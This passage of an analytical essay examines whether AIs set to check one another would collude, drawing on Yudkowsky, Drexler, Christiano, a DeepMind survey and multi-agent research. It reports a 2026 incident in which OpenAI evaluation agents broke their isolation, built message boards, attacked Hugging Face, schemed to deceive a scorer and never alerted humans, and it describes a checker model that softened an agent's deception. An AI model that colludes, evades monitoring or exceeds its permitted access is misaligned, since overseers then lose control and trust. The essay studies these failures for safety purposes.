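Communication matters more for AIs that aren't alike and would have to negotiate. Peter McCluskey's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) gives the example of a kindergarten class that wants more cookies. The children could organise and bargain for them, but one class has little power, and teachers and school boards have communication tools that let them build much stronger organisations. McCluskey was describing how a weaker group can lose. In Drexler's arrangement, the AIs are the ones kept from communicating with each other.

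Letting a single objection stop a project makes it easier for one AI to foil a plot, but it also lets one mistaken critic block a sound design. Suppose twenty critics examine a sound design and each has a 5% chance of objecting to it by mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so people would reject most of their good designs. To avoid this, they need to work out which objections are right, which means they still depend on the judge.

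Shared knowledge is perhaps the most important condition on the list. To simulate the minds that other AIs might have, as Yudkowsky suggested, a superintelligence needs some idea of how people build AIs and what they use them for. Drexler would often leave such knowledge out of training when the task doesn't require it, and he assumes developers can control what information an AI gets. A commenter pointed out that the most powerful models learn from a large part of all the text ever written, so they would share a lot of knowledge.

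The same commenter doubted that developers could limit communication between models deployed over the internet, and expected one large model to outperform a combination of smaller ones. Drexler answered that his opponents claim no arrangement can avoid collusion, so he only needs to show that some can, and examples of others that would fail don't refute him. The commenter thought this standard unhelpful, because people deciding which approaches to pursue want to know how likely each is to succeed.

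Drexler's answer is fair if the question is whether collusion is inevitable. But anyone relying on his conditions needs to know that their own arrangement prevents collusion, ideally before they try it on superintelligences. He doesn't offer a theorem for his conditions, though he wanted something like one from his critics.

### Copies as auditors

The commenter's most specific worry was about copies of a model. If each copy's decision theory leads it to treat the other's choice as tied to its own, the copies have no reason to defect against each other, and nobody knows how to train a model to treat those choices as independent.

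Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling. They will always give the same answer to the same question, including the same deceptive answer, so people should treat any number of copies as a single source of information. Copies given different questions might offer deceptive answers that support each other. He thought that restricting communication could still help, because copies can't coordinate on anything that requires new information they don't share. He also noted that relying on one aligned AI means relying on copies of a single system with no independent check, which he considers strictly riskier.

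Karnofsky sees an advantage in auditors that are similar to the AI they audit. Auditing could accidentally train an AI to deceive its auditors, but deceiving similar auditors may be harder to learn than deceiving people. Copies of an AI could therefore be good at catching it when it tries to deceive them, but useless if they would join its plan.

### What people would do with the weaker AIs

In his 2025 essay, Drexler builds his conditions into what he calls an agency architecture. AIs compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose among the plans with advice from other competing AIs. Specialised AIs then carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the work and report to people. He compares this to present organisations, which already do things far beyond any one person's ability. He thinks neither the parts nor the whole would amount to "a superintelligent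 AI".

He had defended a similar outlook in 2022 by pointing to language models, which were then optimised mainly to predict text and fit poorly into a theory about agents with goals. Developers have since trained such models to carry out long tasks on their own, so the example is now weaker.

Yudkowsky asked how fairly weak AIs would stop stronger ones from destroying the world, even if people could keep the weak ones from cooperating. Drexler replied that the AIs Yudkowsky calls weak could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks on people's own defences, as long as each task had limited time and resources. People could use these AIs to design and build physical defences before any stronger and more hostile AI existed. He argued that the defenders would move first, could gather as many resources as they needed, and could restrict what a future adversary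 could obtain, so whatever stronger AIs then planned would have little effect.

One commenter believed such AIs would be capable enough, but expected less careful researchers to build a more integrated, more dangerous system first. He guessed Drexler's approach would need at least 100 times the resources going into general-purpose systems. He compared it to designing an organism from scratch in DNA while competitors breed animals.

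Drexler's plan works only if collusion stays preventable until the defences are finished. He also thinks his conditions would prevent collusion at superintelligent levels, but the plan could work even if he is wrong about that.

Yudkowsky's other reply applies whether or not AIs cooperate. AIs built to watch other AIs have to think about minds, adversaries and deception. He would rather begin with an AI that has learned nothing about these. If people had to build something, he would build one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and its single intended use, and try to make it accept correction. If it ever started to think about minds, human or artificial, an alarm would go off and the developers would have to end that line of research altogether. If they only interrupted the train of thought and carried on, he expects that they would miss about the twentieth such thought and everyone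 would die. He thinks this plan is doomed too, but much safer than a system of AIs that spy on each other.

Another participant doubted that the technology people needed could be designed without thinking about minds. Yudkowsky's point also applies more to some checkers than to others. An AI that tests whether a proposed material is as strong as its designer claims needs knowledge of physics, not of the designer. But an AI looking for a deliberately hidden fault has to work out where a clever opponent would hide it. Item 35 is about hidden faults, so a checker for Yudkowsky's example would need the knowledge of minds that he wants to leave out.

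### Two debaters or a large ensemble

The researcher who proposed the open agency architecture, a separate plan for building safe AI from many parts, takes a position between Yudkowsky and Drexler. Drexler has convinced him that people could make collusion very unlikely, but he thinks this would take careful design and a large ensemble of AIs. He sides with Yudkowsky on unconstrained two-player games such as debate, where he thinks the probability of collusion probably approaches 1 as the AIs become more superintelligent.

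Drexler's own list supports him on debate. There are only two debaters, and they may be copies of one model. Each reads everything the other writes, and a debate can run for many turns. Both may know how debates work and what they are for. The judge's main protection is that the debaters' scores are opposed, which helps only if the scores are what the debaters care about. A paperclip maximiser and a staples maximiser could both gain by letting the same false claim stand, even though one of them would lose the debate.

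A plotting AI has more parties to fool or recruit when there are more AIs of different kinds. Karnofsky suggests including some AIs that are deliberately limited and therefore less dangerous. A powerful AI would then have to deceive both people and a variety of AIs with different weaknesses. Even so, one of his main fears is that AIs will one day coordinate so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless.

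The open agency architecture also relies on algorithms in which an AI's cleverness affects how quickly an answer arrives but can't make the answer wrong. Branch and bound, a standard method for finding the best of a huge number of options, is an example. It discards a group of options only after proving that nothing in the group can beat the best one found so far. An AI can suggest where to search next, which can save a great deal of time or waste it, but the proof works the same way whoever made the suggestion. Two AIs in these roles could collude to slow the search down, but according to the proposal, they are unlikely to gain power in the world that way.

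That avoids having to know the AIs' incentives or how their training will carry over, but it requires people to state the problem exactly. This is easy for "Find the cheapest route through these cities", but "Find a design that won't hurt anyone" requires a mathematical description of the world and of harm, and an AI could exploit any mistake in it.

### A survey at DeepMind

In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated each item on Yudkowsky's list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists item 35 among the most controversial. Item 34 is not on its lists of items with the most agreement, disagreement or controversy.

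One person agreed with item 35 and found it hard to imagine that sufficiently intelligent AIs would play any game people intended. Another was undecided, but would disagree if the item was meant to apply to debate, for the reasons in Christiano's disagreement 24. These positions are compatible, because someone could expect debate to work for the AIs that people will use first but eventually fail.

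The only comment on item 34 came from someone who wasn't convinced that coordination between superintelligences was an unusually hard case of making an AI accept correction, at least for the AIs people would use for help. If each of those AIs accepts correction, there may be no plot against humans.

The ratings are a rough guide. The team found that people often agreed with an item as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and their answers then tended to fall in the middle. Some of the eight rated short summaries instead of the original text. The summary of item 34 left out the prediction about the twenty superintelligences, so someone could agree with the summary without accepting that prediction.

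Other answers concerned how well people can judge an AI's work. One team member rejected item 30, arguing that verification is easier than generation, as Christiano also believes. Another, commenting on human raters' mistakes, said a major hope was to make the oversight process smarter than the AI it oversees, so that the AI can't easily exploit the mistakes that remain. Debate is one way to attempt this. The team noted that several items divided its members over whether AIs will become useful for alignment research before or after they become good at advanced deception.

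In a note from around the end of 2023, the survey's organiser thought usefulness was slightly ahead so far, citing critiques written by AI models among other things, but warned that this could change. Those models are now several generations old. The organiser hadn't repeated the survey, but guessed that the team's opinions were about the same or had moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky's.

### The argument in 2025

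Yudkowsky and Soares returned to these schemes in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answered the question *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* by saying that if the AIs "get smart enough to matter, they likely collude".

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans who set AIs against each other to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in factions that fight each other, which suits the children. The children also have a chest of treasure, from which they reward any sociopath who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this arrangement could stay stable for long, and they don't expect the children to remain in power once the sociopaths can take the chest.

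This argument depends on who can enforce what and, unlike item 35, doesn't involve reading code or making logical commitments. While the children control the treasure, an informer can expect a reward, and *r* is high. Once the sociopaths can take the treasure, the reward is worth little, because the children may soon have nothing to pay it with. By then, the sociopaths don't need to trust each other much. The argument allows for a period when informing works, and Drexler's plan would need to succeed then.

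More factions wouldn't help the children much unless some factions were kind. Another page of the supplement, *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, says that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, they could perhaps get a tenth of the universe by making many different ones. Drexler's proposal requires less, because its AI critics don't have to be good as long as one of them reports the plot.

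The analogy also leaves out training, on which Christiano's objection depends. The children in the story have to deal with whichever sociopaths live in the city, whereas AI developers repeatedly choose which systems to keep based on how they behave. Christiano therefore thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for training than natural selection. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the currently friendly people carefully ran the breeding programme throughout, he finds it plausible that it would break down only at abilities far beyond those of humans today. Another researcher, who agreed with almost everything else on Christiano's list, was quite unsure what to expect from such an experiment.

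## What present AI systems show about coordination between AIs

Breeding is only an analogy, and people can now watch how real AIs treat each other. Companies run large numbers of language models, and some of these models have begun to work together, with or without permission. But a report that AIs "coordinated" can mean at least four things:

- The AIs cooperate because their instructions or training tell them to.
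- They cooperate by exchanging ordinary messages, as people do when they ask for help or agree on a plan.
- Each cooperates because it knows the other is a copy and expects it to choose the same way.
- Each cooperates because it has verified, by reasoning about the other's code, what the other will do.

Of these four causes of cooperation, Yudkowsky describes only verified reasoning about code in item 35. All four can look the same from outside, and several can operate at once. One way to tell them apart is to remove something that one of them depends on and see whether the cooperation stops.

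| Why the AIs cooperate | What should end the cooperation |
|---|---|
| Instructions or training | Different instructions or training |
| Ordinary messages | Cutting off the messages |
| Each knows the other is a copy | Replacing one copy with a different model |
| Each has verified the other's code | Hiding the code |

Why AIs cooperate hardly matters to someone who relies on them to check each other. A checker that lets a bad design through defeats the scheme, whether it read the designer's code or agreed to a request. The reason matters more for item 34, where Yudkowsky says humans can't take part in coordination between superintelligences. People can send messages too, so AIs that cooperate by messaging haven't excluded humans in the way he describes.

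### Collusion without a secret agreement

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AIs by whether people wanted the AIs to cooperate. If people wanted cooperation and didn't get it, the failure is miscoordination when the AIs share a goal and conflict when their goals differ. If people wanted the AIs to compete, as in a market, and they cooperated instead, the failure is collusion.

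Under this definition, AIs can collude by any means. Two pricing programs could keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices, without exchanging messages or reading each other's code. The other main form of collusion that Hammond and colleagues list is steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Because of steganography, restricting two AIs to harmless-looking text might not stop them from planning together.

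They also point out that developers build and test AIs in isolation, although a growing number of safety proposals, such as debate, depend on how several AIs behave together. A model that passes every test alone could still collude the first time it works with another.

Private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments can stop AIs from reaching agreements that would benefit everyone. The same obstacles should also make it harder for AIs to agree to act against the people in charge.

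### Models that write programs for each other to read

The experiment closest to item 35 uses games like the ones in which FairBot cooperates by finding a proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs instead of choosing actions. They tested how well leading models could predict a program's behavior and classify its strategy. They also had models write programs to play each other, in pairs and in an evolutionary setting that compared how well the strategies survived.

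The models wrote some programs that cooperated, some that aimed for the highest payoff, and some that deceived. They also adapted their programs over repeated games. So present models can take part in these games, but being able to read each other's programs doesn't by itself make them honest.

The repetition makes the cooperation harder to interpret, because players who expect to meet again can cooperate out of ordinary self-interest, without reading each other's code. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, your opponent cooperates until you defect and then defects for ever. If there is always a probability *δ* of another round, cooperating throughout earns you an expected total of 3/(1 − *δ*), while defecting at once earns 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *δ* is one half or more.

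A more basic limit is that the models only have to read each other's programs. The game runs each program as submitted, so the model that wrote it can't back out afterward. The experiment therefore shows cooperation through code, but leaves out the hardest part of Yudkowsky's example, in which the designer itself has to keep the promise and the checker has to predict a neural network.

Deals written as programs could matter even before anyone can interpret a neural network. If two AIs can put part of a deal into a short program, and arrange for something neither controls to run it, they only have to trust the program. This would be much easier for a deal to split a payment than for one to split the universe.

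### Cooperating with a copy

Developers train language models to be agreeable, so a model that cooperates with its copy might do the same with almost anyone, without any reasoning about being a copy. If it cooperated in 80% of one-shot dilemmas against its copy and 80% of those against a different model, playing a copy would have made no difference to how often it cooperated.

A result of 80% against copies and 30% against others would be more interesting, but it would still have two explanations. The model might expect its copy to choose as it does, or it might just favour its own kind. One could separate these by letting the model see that its copy has already cooperated. An EDT agent would then defect, because its choice no longer tells it anything about the copy's. A model that favours copies would still cooperate. (So might an LDT agent, which makes such tests harder to interpret.)

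In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked a range of language models about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. The more capable models tended to favour the answers of evidential decision theory (EDT). Those models are now several generations old. A model trained on the philosophical literature can also give the EDT answer to a question and still not act on it when it has something to lose.

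### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AIs coordinating against the wishes of the people running them occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are separate instances of a model that work on a task with tools, and gave them problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

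About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they examined, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove confidential details.

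Much of the trouble began with tasks that nobody could have solved. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and soon found a general method of working out the data they had to retrieve. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how it worked.

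### How the agents worked together

One agent became the main organiser. It took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and handed out work to others, who often passed parts of that work on. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent.

The agents also developed rules for things they shared, under which an agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case a file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was allowed to replace the file. It looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and put the file back when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

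The agents could also coordinate badly. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Others overwrote each other's work. METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, but finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied.

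In all these cases, the agents cooperated through ordinary messages. The closest they came to verifying each other was a system of signatures, which they introduced after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. An agent can use a signature to check who sent a message, but not whether the sender will keep a promise. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

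The agents tested each other's posted tools before relying on them. This is a little like Yudkowsky's second version of the collusion story, in which the checker reads the code that the designer has hidden in its blueprint. But an agent can test a short tool in a few minutes, and none of them had to predict what a new superintelligence would do after taking over the world.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

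Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. An agent might disable its own target program to see what replaced it, or send information about the scorer that would arrive only after its run had ended. Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that had little time left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer still had a lot of time and worried about giving it up, but concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

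That agent thought it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the answer improperly, so its *r*, the value of refusing to take part, was close to zero. Suppose instead that an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and that an experiment would forfeit this chance but make each of 300 others one percentage point more likely to pass. On average, the agent loses 0.05 of a pass and the others gain three. The experiment is therefore worthwhile to the agent if it cares about another's pass more than one sixtieth as much as its own.

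Agents with more to lose could be more careful. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer prepared a version for its own final submission, but deleted it minutes before submitting, after estimating that the risk to its task was greater than the likely benefit.

Still, pure self-interest doesn't explain the pattern very well. A trick that fooled the scorer would have helped every agent, so a selfish one should have let others do the work. METR didn't notice agents free-riding like this, and it found that explicit trades were rare. In one, an agent offered to watch over another's files if the other would do the same.

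The investigators had an AI classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The AI found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Some agents had several reasons. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely, so the exact numbers may be wrong, but most of these agents seem to have joined more for a shared practical aim than out of loyalty.

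Agents wrote about fairness, altruism and usefulness, and one wrote, "We should obey collective." None of the reasons on the list involves expecting copies to make the same choice.

### Nobody told the humans

Schemes in which AIs check each other need at least one AI to report misconduct. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing. It found between three and six, but none of them alerted a human.

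If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 1 in 400 chance of reporting, independent of the others, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95%. So either these agents were extremely unlikely to report, or whatever kept one quiet kept the others quiet too. Either explanation gives less reason to expect that adding more AIs will produce an informer.

But nobody had asked these agents to inform. Some thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it, and others posted their concerns to the message board as if that were reporting to an authority. A checker in a real scheme would have instructions to report, a channel for doing so, and training that rewarded it. These agents' failure to report is evidence about AIs that lack such instructions, channels, and training.

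The agents were aware that they were doing something wrong. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and at least one recognised it as malicious and stayed out, but the attack went on without it. Another agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when a fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. These were real refusals, but the plot could survive them, and Drexler expects collusion to be easier when that is the case. Of his six conditions, only the number of AIs clearly pointed toward collusion being harder.

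OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, which don't rely on any of the agents informing on the others, might also have interfered. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the monitoring it uses in products would have identified the activity as unsafe. METR didn't assess the safeguards but thinks OpenAI's usual filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

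### Copies with a common aim

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol.

Being copies may have helped the agents coordinate. The first message on the main board was so terse that an outsider could hardly have understood it, yet other agents often seemed to grasp such messages immediately. METR suggests that the same or similar agents doing similar tasks may share a lot of context without stating it. That would make copies better at communicating, whereas the twins in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate through reasoning, without messages.

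Sol's participation shows that an agent didn't have to be an exact copy to join in. It doesn't show much more, because both models came from the same company and a small minority might have followed a large majority. A better test would give roughly equal numbers of agents from several companies the same opportunity.

Training is another possible explanation. A researcher at OpenAI told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI also said it had trained the internal model while agents were already using an earlier, unintended message board. The model may have learned there that looking for other agents is useful. The investigators didn't examine how much either kind of training contributed, so cooperation that came from training can't be separated from cooperation that came from messages. Agents from other companies have also improvised message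 boards, so OpenAI's training can't be the only explanation.

The agents had different tasks, but their goals were compatible, unlike those of the paperclip and staples maximisers. One agent's pass took nothing from the others, so they never had to divide a prize or judge whether a partner that won would hand over a share. An agent that cared slightly about its peers' success had enough reason to help them, whereas a paperclip maximiser doesn't care about staples at all and would need something in return.

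One small episode hints at how AIs might act when their interests do diverge. An agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had used it, in case other agents rushed to use it too and someone closed the loophole. Conflicts of interest like this would presumably be much more common among superintelligences that had to share one universe.

The incident supports item 35's conclusion better than its proposed mechanism. Large numbers of agents cooperated against the purpose of a test, well before they could verify each other's code and without solving any problem in decision theory. But the incident gives very little support to the prediction that twenty AIs with rival goals would do the same. More capable AIs would presumably make fewer blunders with their forty-second vetoes, but greater ability wouldn't by itself give them a common aim.

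### A lenient checker

The investigation was also a small test of AIs checking AIs. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, and spent about $400,000 in free computing credits.

Sol often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change as harmless. Sol's account didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators had another instance of Sol review the case, its review suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the agent had the message board's approval.

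METR found no specific evidence that either instance had understated the deception on purpose, but it couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the investigators somewhere. It also found plenty of ordinary mistakes. A lenient reading like this doesn't require coordination. The checker had nothing to gain from the agent it was judging and couldn't have made a deal with it. If similar models tend to see things the same way, people can still lose much of the benefit of a second opinion.

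A more capable checker would make fewer mistakes, though it wouldn't necessarily be less sympathetic. A model from a different company might be less sympathetic if its training had been different enough.

### Warnings before July

In April 2026, three months before the attack, a LessWrong user reviewed how the technical items on Yudkowsky's list had held up. The user agreed with item 34 without comment and answered item 35 only by quoting someone else's reply.

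The rest of the review is more relevant to whether checking schemes could work for long enough to be useful. The reviewer still agreed with most of the list, but thought that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Developers had trained AIs on huge numbers of short tasks, as Christiano expected, and the AIs had become useful through close collaboration with people before they could do anything like design nanotechnology by themselves. In the reviewer's opinion, people need to get safely from each model to the next and improve their safety methods as they go, so the methods that work on today's models don't have to work on a superintelligence.

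One commenter replied that danger may not grow as steadily as capability. Several models in a row could look harmless, and then a slightly more capable one could learn to behave well in tests until the company deployed it.

The OpenAI incident gives some support to the reviewer's picture, because the agents' coordination began small and visible. OpenAI traces it to 12 May, when an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff connected suspicious activity to an evaluation in which agents were using an improvised board. The person on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

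People could learn from these early failures only if they recognised them, and the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet see why messages between agents mattered. When the agents' heavy use brought down the shared service in early July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted it from a clean copy. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were leaving each other messages again.
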